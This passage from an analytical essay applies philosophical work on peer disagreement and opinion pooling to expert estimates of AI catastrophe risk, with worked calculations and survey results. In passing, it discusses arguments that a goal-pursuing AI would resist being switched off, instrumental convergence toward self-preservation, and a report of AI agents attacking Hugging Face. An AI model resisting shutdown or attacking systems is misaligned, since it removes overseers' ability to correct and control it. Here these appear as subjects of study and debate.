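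He still rejects the equal weight view, because it makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have formed opinions. Two peers at 80% and 20% would have to move to 50% whatever the evidence supported. And if the evidence supported 30% but two peers misread it and arrived at 70% and 90%, they could make 80% a reasonable belief just by splitting the difference. Christensen replies that conciliation is the right response to one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion, but doesn't excuse earlier mistakes. The two peers' belief can therefore still be unreasonable, because they misread the original evidence.

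Under Kelly's *total evidence view*, what people should believe depends on both the first-order evidence and how others judged it. The table shows what the researcher at 1% and the peer at 50% should believe under each of the three views.

| View | If the evidence supports 1% | If the evidence supports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | about 25% | about 25% |
| Steadfast, in its strictest form | 1% | 50% |
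| Total evidence | between 1% and 25% | between 25% and 50% |

No figure in the table is below 1%. The steadfast and total evidence views could lead to a lower figure if the evidence supported much less than 1%, but someone would have to show that from evidence about AI, not from the disagreement.

On Kelly's view, how much opinions should count compared with the first-order evidence depends on how strong that evidence is and how many independent peers disagree. Strong evidence can outweigh a few dissenters, but enough independent peers can outweigh the evidence. Kelly also points out that another person's belief is evidence only if it is a reliable sign of the truth, as red litmus paper is a reliable sign of acid. The evidence about extinction from AI is thin, so opinions could deserve most of the weight if they met this condition. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can estimate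 this risk reliably, the optimist has little reason to move towards the pessimist, equally little reason to trust her own 1%, and no reason to replace it with zero.

Opinions also count for less when people haven't reached them independently. None of the 59 safety leaders polled in February 2026 answered below 5%, but many of them have presumably read the same arguments and discussed them with one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 59 independent judgements would be. The same is true of optimists who work together and have talked one another out of worrying.

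Both sides may also be reasonable. Kelly thinks the same evidence often allows more than one reasonable credence, so two researchers could differ slightly without either being at fault. Christensen doubts that this justifies ignoring a peer. He imagines two doctors with the same patient and test results. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is 35% confident. If the first doctor admits that her colleague's figure is just as well supported as hers, it would be wrong to put the patient through the treatment just because 65% is the figure she reached.

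Similarly, a minister who calls estimates of 1% and 50% equally reasonable can't then act on whichever suits her. The further apart two estimates are, the less likely both are to be reasonable. Christensen once thought the case for conciliation was closely tied to the idea that evidence supports exactly one credence, but he told the interview site 3:16 that he now considers them largely separate issues.

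### Whether optimists and pessimists are peers

The equal weight view requires people who disagree to move to a middle position only if they consider each other peers. Christensen's principle of *Independence* stops them from avoiding this by dismissing anyone who disagrees with them as a poor judge. Under this principle, when people decide how much another person's opinion on a question should count, they shouldn't rely on their own reasoning about that question. An optimist who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely may not dismiss Hinton as a poor judge of AI merely because he disagrees.

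Independence does allow people to discount an opinion on grounds separate from the dispute itself. If a mother is sure that her child is the best violinist in the school, others can discount her opinion without hearing the child play, because parents tend to overrate their children. Similarly, some people discount AI companies' warnings because hype is profitable, while others discount the same companies' reassurances because they profit when the public is calm. Independence permits both suspicions because they concern the companies' motives rather than the risk. It doesn't settle whether the suspicions are correct, which depends on how one chooses between experts.

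People may also want to dismiss a number because it strikes them as absurd. Christensen varies the restaurant example so that the friend's answer is $450, which is more than the whole bill. The diner who got $43 can safely dismiss it because she has also checked it against the total, which one share can't exceed. That check is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't made it. Her confidence doesn't justify the dismissal, because she might have been just as confident when the friend said $45.

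An estimate of exactly zero for AI catastrophe fails a similar check, since no evidence could change it. Estimates of 1% and 50% both pass, although each may seem absurd to someone who gives the other. Elga thinks that two people who find each other's answers insane should still consider themselves equally likely to be right if each was wrong in about half of their past disputes of this kind.

Disputes over politics and morals are harder. Elga gives the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about abortion, but also about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights matter much in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so even when she sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. She doesn't count Beth as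 a peer on the question, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion as much weight as her own.

A critic could answer that Ann should set aside her views on the whole cluster of questions, since Beth disputes all of them. Elga replies that too little of Ann's outlook would then remain for her to use in judging Beth. She might know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether mathematical ability makes someone good at ethics is itself an ethical question.

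The chance of an AI catastrophe also depends on many other questions that experts dispute, such as how soon companies will build superintelligent AI, whether people could control it, how much it would need humans to act in the physical world, and whether governments would step in. An optimist who thinks a pessimist is wrong about most of these has little reason to expect the pessimist to be right about the overall risk, and the pessimist can reason the same way about the optimist. Elga's account can therefore explain how a field stays divided without anyone in it being unreasonable.

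But AI researchers have more in common than Ann and Beth do, so the comparison is only partly apt. Even Hinton and LeCun, whose estimates are far apart, can read the same papers and run the same tests. Elga thinks people who agree on a significant part of their outlook and differ only on some closely linked issues may well be peers or nearly so, and should give each other's views significant weight. Unlike Ann and Beth, who can't measure whether people have souls, AI researchers can also check the answers to some of their linked questions, such as how quickly AI systems improve at a task.

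Elga considers the objection that his view encourages people to listen only to those who already agree with them. He answers that they should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view requires much more deference than most people show. But this is still a danger in AI. If worried researchers count mainly other worried researchers as peers, most of the opinions they give weight to will confirm their own, and the same is true of optimists.

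Exact peers may be rare, as the title of the 2012 paper *Disagreement: What's the Problem? or A Good Peer is Hard to Find* suggests. But the argument for moving toward a colleague's view doesn't depend on exact equality. In another version of the doctors' case, Christensen supposes the colleague is slightly more reliable and concludes that the first doctor should move slightly more than halfway.

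Giving the other side even a small chance of being right can raise a low estimate a great deal. Suppose an optimist who puts the risk at 1% thinks there is a one in ten chance that a pessimist who puts it at 50% has judged the evidence correctly, and a nine in ten chance that her own judgment is correct. Her estimate should then be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, nearly six times her original figure. A pessimist who gives the optimist the same one in ten chance only drops from 50% to about 45%. To stay near 1%, the optimist needs reasons independent of the disputed question to be almost sure that the pessimist is wrong.

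### Researchers in the dispute and people watching it

Most people who have to decide what to do about AI are not part of the dispute. Kelly describes an onlooker who has no access to the evidence and knows only that one of two equally well-informed people gives a claim a probability of 20% and the other gives it 80%. Kelly thinks 50% is at least as reasonable for that onlooker as any other figure. By the same reasoning, a minister who knows only that one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and an equally qualified expert puts it at 50% would end up at about 25%.

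She also can't refuse to compromise in the ways that a researcher can. She hasn't judged the evidence, so she has no estimate of her own to keep, as the steadfast view would allow. If she has no opinions about superintelligence and the other linked questions, she can't use them to decide that one expert is no peer, as Ann does. She can still look for signs that one expert is more reliable than the other. If she finds none, the equal weight and total evidence views both imply that she should take a position midway between the two experts.

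An onlooker who can assess the evidence is in a better position. Christensen considers two peers, one at 20% and the other at 80%, when the evidence supports 20%. On the equal weight view, the peer at 20% should move to 50%, even though he judged the evidence correctly. A third peer who also finds that the evidence supports 20% should end up somewhere below 50%, because she has one outside opinion for her reading and one against it. The peer at 20% has only one outside opinion, which is against his.

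An expert can't use his own opinion to check whether that opinion is right. Christensen explains why with the example of a drug trial participant who is told there is a 50% chance he has taken a pill that impairs his algebra without his noticing. He should become much less confident of his answers to algebra problems, but the news about his pill is irrelevant to anyone else working on the same problems.

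In the AI example, if a government scientist studies the evidence and arrives at 1%, the plain average of her estimate and the two experts' estimates of 1% and 50% is about 17%. If she arrives at 50%, the average is about 34%. Her work changes the average either way, so a government learns more by employing people who can examine the evidence than by only counting experts.

Philosophers disagree about these views too, which is awkward for conciliationists. Brian Weatherson bases an objection on the fact that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) accepts that a fully conciliatory view can give incoherent advice when people disagree about how to respond to disagreement. He therefore recommends moving toward the other side's view on many matters, but not on that one. This exception doesn't help optimists or pessimists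 about AI who want to keep their view unchanged, because the risk from AI isn't a question about how to respond to disagreement.

### How scientists say they respond

Scientists in different fields report different habits. In *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,367 people between January and April 2017: 457 climate scientists, 200 climate policy experts, 99 astrophysicists who work on cosmic rays, 697 undergraduates at a university in Dublin and 1,914 alumni of a university in Buffalo, New York. The astrophysicists answered about their own field, and everyone else answered about climate change. Each person received one of two questionnaires.

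One of the questionnaires asked respondents whether they sometimes become less confident when they learn that equally well-informed people hold significantly different opinions. They answered on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement), with 4 as neutral.

| Group | "I sometimes become less confident" | "I usually wonder how well informed the dissenter is" |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysicists | 4.5 | 4.1 |
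| Climate scientists | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Undergraduates | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Climate policy experts | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Alumni | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Only the astrophysicists leaned towards conciliation (middle column). The other groups, on average, doubted that an expert who rejects the field's dominant view is as well informed as other experts (last column). If their doubts are justified, they aren't breaking any conciliatory rule, because the dissenter isn't a peer.

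Beebe and colleagues suggest that climate scientists are used to seeing pundits pose as experts in the media, and that astrophysicists are more tolerant because their data have so many gaps. They caution that climate scientists might be more conciliatory about less politicised subjects. The study also relied on self-reports from people recruited mostly through mailing lists. It can't show how they behave in an actual dispute, or how they should.

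The public was also more suspicious of scientists' motives than the scientists were. On a scale from 0 to 4, the alumni rated financial incentives at 3.2 as a cause of disagreement about climate change, while climate scientists rated them at 2.1. Astrophysicists rated them at only 1.2 as a cause of disagreement in their own field.

AI research resembles cosmic ray physics in having little data, at least about catastrophe, and climate science in being surrounded by money and politics. If AI researchers respond to disagreement the way climate scientists say they do, some of the split may persist because each camp doubts that the other is well informed. The study included no AI researchers, so it can't show whether they respond this way.

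## How combining the estimates changes the answer

Policymakers who listen to both sides still have to combine their estimates, and the result depends heavily on the method. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial study offers a simple example, with two figures to combine: 20% from the concerned group and 0.12% from the sceptics. Different methods give anything from about 0.03% to more than 20%.

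In their survey *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) conclude that no single method of combining estimates suits every purpose. Each is reasonable only under certain assumptions about where the experts' numbers come from and why they differ.

### Averaging the probabilities

The *linear pool* is a weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities. If the experts give p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and their weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ add up to 1, then:

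linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights, the adversarial study's figures give 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12%, which is about 10%.

A weighted average is the right calculation for someone who thinks one of the two groups has judged the evidence correctly but doesn't know which. Each group's weight is the probability that it is right, and the sum follows from the rules of probability. An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, argues for the arithmetic average and gives the example of a person who knows nothing about a subject and hears a probability of 10% from one expert and 1% from another. The arithmetic average is 5.5%.

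Linear pooling also bases the pooled probability of an event only on the probabilities the experts gave that event, and it matches the experts whenever they all agree. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, report a proof that no other method meets both conditions when there are more than two possible outcomes. The first condition prevents anyone from shifting the pooled probability of extinction by adding or removing survey questions. Dietrich and List think these properties make linear pooling a fair procedure, but not the best way to use what the experts know.

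*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes some faults of averaging. If a person whose estimate is 30% meets a peer at 50%, she moves to 40%, and if she then meets a peer at 80%, she moves to 60%. If she had met them in the opposite order, she would have ended at 52.5%. Averaging all three estimates at once gives 53.3%.

Each expert's estimate sets a lower limit on the linear pool. No probability or weight is negative, so the other experts can't reduce the sum. If an expert who says *p* has weight *w*, the pool is therefore at least *w* × *p*. For example, an expert who says 20% and has a weight of one tenth keeps the pool at 2% or more, even if everyone else says zero.

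For the adversarial study we can work out exactly how little weight the concerned group must have for the pool to fall below 1%:

w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12% < 1%
w × 19.88% < 0.88%
w < about 4.4%

A minister who pools this way will get a figure below 1% only if he or she is almost 96% sure that the sceptics are the ones to believe. The same reasoning applies to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, in which 26% of the pooled answers were estimates of at least 25%, and another 25% were estimates between 10% and 25%. Even if all the other answers were zero, the plain average would be at least 0.26 × 25% + 0.25 × 10%, or 9%.

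The lower limit depends on the weight given to the concerned group, though, so we can't conclude from it that the risk is at least 1%. If that group's judgement is worthless, its weight should be zero and the limit disappears. How much weight each group deserves depends on its expertise and track record, and can't be settled by arithmetic.

### Averaging the odds

The *logarithmic pool* averages odds instead of probabilities, and it averages them by multiplying. The odds of an event with probability *p* are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. If the experts' odds are o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, then:

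pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ
pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. The sceptics' 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. Multiplying by the other group's odds of 0.25 gives 0.0003, and the square root is about 0.017. That is a probability of 1.7%, a sixth of what the linear pool gives.

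The two methods differ most in how they treat very small numbers. If one expert says 50% and another says 1%, the linear pool is 25.5% and the logarithmic pool is 9%. If the second expert says 0.01% instead, the linear pool only falls to 25%, but the logarithmic pool falls to 1%. That larger drop is justified if the second expert can really tell a one in a hundred risk from a one in ten thousand risk. If the expert would use either number just to mean "unlikely", the drop doesn't reflect any difference in opinion.

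The main argument for the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is taken into account before or after the estimates are combined, a property statisticians call *external Bayesianity*. Suppose an event occurs that both groups agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each group multiplies its odds by ten, so the concerned group moves to 71% and the sceptics move to 1.2%. The logarithmic pool of these new figures is 15%. If officials instead take the old pooled figure of 1.7% and multiply its odds by ten, they also get 15%. With the linear pool, averaging the new figures gives 36%, while updating the old average gives 53%, so a government's answer would depend on whether the experts or the officials took the evidence into account first.

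Defenders of the linear pool can reasonably reply that the weights should have changed too. The concerned group thought the event 2.8 times as likely as it would be if no catastrophe were coming (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1), while the sceptics thought it only about 1.01 times as likely. Its occurrence is therefore evidence that the concerned group is right. By Bayes' rule, that group's weight rises from 50% to about 73%, and pooling the updated estimates with the new weights gives 53%, the same as updating the old average. The inconsistency therefore arises only if the weights stay fixed when new evidence arrives.

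The logarithmic pool is also inconsistent, because its result can depend on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose two experts both put AI catastrophe at 20%. One divides it into 19% for extinction and 1% for permanent disempowerment, and the other does the opposite. If we pool their odds for catastrophe as a whole, we get 20%. But we can also pool extinction, disempowerment and no catastrophe separately, by taking the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each and scaling the results to add up to 100%. Extinction and disempowerment then come to about 4.9% each, so the risk of catastrophe is 9.8%, less than half of what both experts said. The linear pool gives 20% either way. Since the surveys mostly combine extinction and disempowerment, an analyst using a logarithmic pool would have to justify treating them as one outcome.

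On forecasting sites, where most questions eventually get an answer, logarithmic pools have often scored better than linear pools, which average the probabilities. One explanation is that the forecasters were underconfident and the logarithmic pool corrected for this, since it usually gives a more extreme figure than an average. Nobody can check whether people are underconfident about extinction, so those results are weak evidence about which pool to use for it.

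Dietrich and List think geometric pooling, which includes the logarithmic pool, is best when everyone's opinion rests on the same information. This seems to favour it for AI, since researchers read much the same papers. But averaging probabilities makes more sense when people with the same information differ because they hold rival theories, only one of which can be right. The disagreement in the adversarial study looks more like a clash of theories than random error in judging the same evidence.

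### What a single zero does

If one expert says exactly 0%, the product of the odds is zero, so the logarithmic pool is 0% even if a thousand other experts say 50%. An answer of 100% means infinite odds and makes the pool 100%. The AI Impacts answers from 2023 included both 0% and 100%, so their logarithmic pool is undefined unless someone removes or changes some of them.

An analyst who replaces the zeros with very small numbers has to decide how small to make them. The table shows how an eleventh expert's estimate changes each pooled estimate when the other ten experts all say 10%.

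| Eleventh expert's estimate | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| One in a million | 9.1% | 3.7% |
| One in a trillion | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Exactly zero | 9.1% | 0% |

The linear pool is about 9% in every row. The logarithmic pool depends mostly on whether the eleventh expert meant one in a million or one in a trillion, and few people have a view on that. This matters in practice because some superforecasters gave estimates below one in a million.

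A few very high estimates can dominate the linear pool, which averages the probabilities, just as a few very low ones can dominate a geometric mean. If a hundred experts say 0.1% and one says 99%, the linear pool rises from 0.1% to almost 1.1%, while the logarithmic pool rises only to 0.11%.

### The middle answer

The *median* avoids both problems. It is the middle estimate when all are arranged in order, or the midpoint between the two middle ones if their number is even. It stays the same whether the lowest answer is 1% or zero, and whether the highest is 30% or 100%. This makes the median a good summary of what a typical respondent thinks and a sensible protection against careless answers.

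The median is a poor guide to action because it ignores how far apart the estimates are. Suppose 60 experts say 0.1% and 40 say 50%. The median is 0.1%, the same as if all 100 had said 0.1%. Someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean, which is about 20%.

Medians also can't simply be added together. If one expert gives 10% to extinction and zero to disempowerment, another does the reverse, and a third gives zero to both, the median is zero for each outcome but 10% for "extinction or disempowerment". With only two figures, as in the adversarial study, the median is the same as the arithmetic mean, about 10%. With more figures the two can differ, and in AI Impacts' 2024 data the mean was nearly twice the median.

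### Treating an estimate as evidence

All the methods above give a figure between the lowest and highest estimates. A strict Bayesian's figure might fall outside that range, because she treats each expert's estimate as evidence. She starts with her own odds and multiplies them by how much more likely the expert would be to give that estimate if the claim were true than if it were false.

Few people could do this properly. Easwaran and colleagues calculate that someone considering just two claims, and two peers who answer in steps of ten percentage points, would need opinions about more than 300,000 combinations of facts and answers. They therefore propose a shortcut called *Upco*, short for "updating on the credences of others". If two people have credences *p* and *q*, both should move to:

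pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This is the same as multiplying their odds. It matches the full Bayesian calculation if, for example, the chance that a peer reports a credence of *q* is proportional to *q* when the claim is true and to 1 − *q* when it is false.

Upco allows for the effect Christensen described, in which peers who agree should become more confident than either was alone. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two friends watch a horse race and each is 80% sure that the same horse won. Upco raises each friend's confidence to 94%.

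For low estimates, Upco works in the other direction. If one expert says 10% and another says 20%, the combined figure is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7%, which is lower than either estimate. This happens because the basic rule treats 50% as neutral and counts anything below it as evidence against the claim. That would be appropriate if both experts had started at 50% and then found separate reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely.

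But the experts may have started from a probability other than 50%. Easwaran and colleagues describe friends in Southern California who wonder whether Saturday will be sunny. It is sunny there on 80% of days, so a friend who says 80% adds no information, and 80% should be the neutral point. To correct for a shared starting point, we divide the product of the two experts' odds by the starting odds. The table shows this calculation for the experts at 10% and 20%.

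| Shared starting point | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 1% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

The last row follows from the assumptions, though it looks absurd. An expert who moved from 0.1% to 10% must have found evidence that multiplied the odds by 111. The other expert, who moved from 0.1% to 20%, must have found evidence that multiplied them by about 250. If the two bodies of evidence are entirely separate, we should use both, which turns starting odds of 1 to 999 into nearly 28 to 1 in favour.

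The result of combining the two figures from the adversarial study also depends on where the groups started. The combined estimate is 0.03% if both groups started at 50%, 2.9% if they started at 1%, and 23% if they started at 0.1%. Surveys record people's final estimates but not their starting ones, and people could defend starting points from near zero to near 100%, depending on which past events they think AI resembles.

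Upco also requires the experts' evidence to be independent, which it isn't for AI catastrophe, because researchers share papers, arguments and published polls. Easwaran and colleagues show that when several people have considered the same fact, unweighted Upco counts it once for each of them. If ten experts had all considered a fact that ought to triple the odds, the odds would be multiplied by 59,049. They suggest giving dependent experts smaller weights. For example, if five people's opinions are worth three independent ones, each person gets a weight of three fifths. But they know of no simple formula for these weights, and nobody has estimated how many independent judgements the AI surveys contain.

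*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows that lay people can sometimes use the Upco rule to resolve a disagreement between experts, because in some cases it effectively adds one person's evidence to another's. This works best when the experts have different evidence, as when two doctors have run different tests.

For people who share evidence and interpret it differently, Easwaran and colleagues recommend combining their opinions about what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence on AI supports either a 20% risk or a 0.12% risk. Two researchers independently conclude, with 75% confidence, that it supports 20%, so both put the risk at about 15%. When they learn that they agree, Upco raises their confidence in that reading to 90% and their risk estimate to 18%. Applying Upco directly to their risk estimates would have lowered the estimate to 3%. If one researcher is instead 75%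 sure of the high reading and the other is 75% sure of the low one, they end up undecided between the two, with an estimate of about 10%, which is the linear average of their original estimates.

### The essay that arrived at 1.6%

The choice of average mattered in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a health economist's entry in a competition on forecasting AI. The essay's headline estimate was a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, assuming AGI is invented. That was about a tenth of the 15% that the Future Fund, the charitable fund that ran the competition, had given as its central estimate.

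The essay uses a 2021 model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, all of which must happen. For example, safe systems must be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and a misbehaving AI must be able to disempower humanity. The economist asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each step was if the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the six average answers gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe.

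To account for how much the answers varied, the economist then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six numbers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Over half of the results were below 3%, because a high answer to one step can't offset a low answer to another. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth at 100% can't raise that. But about one result in twenty was 50% or more. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of all the results, calculated from their odds.

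Readers objected that the geometric mean of the odds was the wrong average for a decision. One described a person who thinks her chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability, so her overall chance is 25%. If winning pays $80 and losing costs $20, she would gain $5 on average and should take the bet. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 9% chance, which would lead her to turn it down. The same reader put the arithmetic mean of the 5,000 results at 9.65%, six times the headline figure.

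The lower limit on linear pools leads to the same conclusion. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is 50% or more, the overall risk must be at least 0.05 × 50%, or 2.5%. That is above 1.6% even before counting the other results.

Another reader noticed that the averages for the six steps were also geometric means of odds. A geometric mean of odds tends to be higher than a plain average when the probabilities are above 50%, as most answers to the individual steps were, and lower when they are small. So the method raised the 18.7% figure and lowered the 1.6% figure. With plain averages throughout, the two figures would agree, because the average product of independent draws equals the product of their averages. Accounting for variation therefore doesn't by itself lower the risk.

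The economist answered that the data were people's forecasts, that a geometric mean is a reasonable way to pool forecasts, and that the whole distribution matters more than either average. If the risk might be very low or very high, we could prepare a strategy for each case and spend money on finding out which is true. This is a good argument for research, but a government that must decide before it finds out should still use the arithmetic mean.

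The essay acknowledges that the method also fails if the steps are correlated. If a pessimist gives 90% to each of three steps and an optimist gives 10%, their overall estimates are 73% and 0.1%, which average 36.5%. Mixing their answers at random creates hypothetical people who are pessimistic about some steps and optimistic about others, and the average falls to 12.5%. Someone who thinks safe AI is hard to build may well also think that a misbehaving AI is hard to stop, so random mixing probably made the results too low. Some readers also objected that a model in which six things must all go wrong leaves out other routes to disaster.

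The survey contained answers of 0% and 100%, which the economist changed to 1% and 99%. Without that change, a single zero would have made the geometric mean zero. The change also had the odd effect of counting someone who answered 99.9% as more certain than someone who answered 100%.

Even so, the essay's author doesn't dismiss the danger. They compare 1.6% to the risk of dying while donating bone marrow to a stranger, and would think very hard before accepting that risk.

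### Which assumptions favour which inference

The minimum-estimate inference works only if the combined figure is at least as high as the lowest credible estimate, and this holds for the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median. With the linear pool, people who fear AI catastrophe can make their case without excluding those who answer zero, as long as some worried experts keep a few percent of the weight. With the logarithmic pool, they have to argue about who is credible, because a few people near zero can pull the result down. For the adversarial study's figures, the logarithmic pool falls below 1% when the concerned group has less than about 40% of the weight, while the linear pool does so only when that group has less than 4.4%.

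People who want to discount the risk can get a lower estimate from the logarithmic pool, and the lowest, 0.03%, from Upco with a starting point of 50%. But to accept that figure, they would have to believe that sceptics and worried experts both began by thinking an existential catastrophe was as likely as not, and then found entirely separate evidence against it. Hardly anyone on either side would describe their reasoning that way. Even 0.03% by 2100 is about one in 250,000 a year, which is above the one in a million that Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers broadly acceptable for an individual.

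The disagreement itself does not produce the low figure either. If both groups had said 0.12%, Upco with a starting point of 50% would give about one in 700,000. Because one group said 20%, the result is about 200 times higher.

People who think the split shows only that nobody knows could pool the estimates into an imprecise credence, an approach Elkin and Pettigrew discuss. Here that would be the range from 0.12% to 20%. This avoids choosing weights or a type of average, but the minister still has to decide how to act on the range.

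## Whose estimates should count

The discounting inference and the minimum-estimate inference both start from what "experts" think, which depends on who counts as an expert. Machine-learning researchers build AI systems, AI safety researchers study how those systems could go wrong, and superforecasters know less about AI but have good forecasting records on other questions. In the surveys, safety researchers tend to give the highest estimates of the risk and superforecasters the lowest.

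In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He proposed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree with it, its credentials, its interests and biases, and its track record.

Alvin Goldman distinguished two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert holds unusually many true beliefs about a subject's main questions and can use them to answer new ones. In the weak sense, an expert only needs to know the evidence and how leading researchers assess it. Yann LeCun, who puts the risk below 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99.9%, can both be experts in the weak sense, but at most one of them can be largely right about AI catastrophe.

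### A question without a profession

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, writes in *AI Timelines* that nobody holds a credential for forecasting when world-changing AI will arrive. The question draws on computer science, neuroscience, economic history and the philosophy of probability, among other subjects, and no academic field is devoted to it. Forecasting a catastrophe is harder still, because it also requires a view on whether people could control such systems.

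Karnofsky thinks relying only on AI researchers would be like relying on oil or solar companies to forecast climate change. People who build a technology know part of the picture, but forecasting is a different activity. Grace and colleagues likewise call the people they surveyed "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and their 2023 results support this. When they asked researchers how likely machines were to outperform people at every task by certain years, the answers put a 50% chance 34 years away. When they asked other researchers in which year the chance would reach certain levels, the answers put it 17 years away. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected such machines 11 years earlier than the rest.

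The combined forecast also moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so part of the change was a sensible response to news. But people who understood the pace of progress well should have been less surprised.

Superforecasters earned that title by forecasting well on questions that were settled fairly soon. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Tetlock, the best-known researcher on superforecasters, and his co-authors argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

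AI safety researchers have come closest to studying the question itself. But Goldman points out that a credential partly reflects agreement, because established members of a field certify newcomers who accept its basic methods and claims. Someone who thinks the basic claims of AI safety are wrong therefore won't see a fellowship in the field as good evidence of expertise.

No group is trained to forecast this outcome. That is a good objection to all the estimates, including the low ones, so it is not a reason to trust LeCun's figure over Geoffrey Hinton's.

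### Judging the arguments from outside

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a layperson can't check it and *exoteric* if a layperson can. The statement that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face is exoteric, because anyone can confirm it. Claims about whether more capable systems would resist being switched off are esoteric, as is much of the case for or against catastrophe.

A layperson can still compare experts by watching them debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks the first probably knows more. This test rarely produces a winner in AI, because both sides keep finding replies. Optimists say that people can turn off an AI that misbehaves. Pessimists reply that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to prevent that, and optimists answer that AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. Goldman also warns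 against judging by speed and polish, which skilled debaters can have without knowing more. The warning applies to anyone who follows this dispute through podcasts.

### Whether unworried researchers know the arguments

Some optimists may never have encountered the arguments they reject. To test this, Field surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field asked how well they knew several concepts, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation.

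Only 21% knew that idea well or fairly well. Field's abstract mistakenly says that only they had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 63% had never heard of it or knew only its name. A third of the experts knew equally little about the problem of aligning AI with human values.

The least worried experts were also the least familiar with these ideas. Among experts who knew about *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it, and quotes Yampolskiy's remark that a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert.

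If that is right, the optimists' estimates should count for less, because the optimists haven't considered arguments that might have changed their estimates. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak (−0.23), so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Also, 51% of the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so many of them evidently accept something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

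The other explanation is that people who were already worried went looking for these ideas. About ten of the 111 were safety researchers, most from the fellowship programme that funded the study. We would expect them to know the vocabulary and to worry, so they may account for part of the correlation.

Field also ran a small experiment relevant to the two explanations. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading a short text. Some read a warning about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or one of two other warnings about technology, and the rest read a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the different texts had similar effects. If ignorance were the main reason for optimism, a good introduction might have shifted opinions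 more. But one short passage is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

Safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about standard machine-learning concepts, so an optimist could argue in turn that they worry because they know less about how the systems work. A better study would question students before and after a long course on AI risk, and include those who dropped out.

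### Who joins the field

Most people who study AI risk full time chose to, and that choice can make the field's estimates higher than the arguments justify. Suppose that after reading the same arguments, 900 students put the risk at 1% and 100 put it at 20%. Half of the worried students take up safety work, and so do one in twenty of the others. The field then has 50 people at 20% and 45 at 1%. The median estimate rises from 1% among all the students to 20% in the field, and the mean rises from 2.9% to 11%.

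Someone who thinks AI will end in disaster has a reason not to build it, so machine-learning researchers may be less worried about it than equally well-informed people who chose other careers. Some people may also take up AI research or forecasting because they expect the technology to have enormous consequences, good or bad. Nobody knows how large these selection effects are.

People may specialise in AI risk because they already worry about it, but that doesn't make them wrong. Doctors who specialise in a new disease are mostly those who think it matters, and they may be right. Still, a poll of specialists doesn't show how many people the arguments about AI risk would persuade.

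### Who gains from the answer

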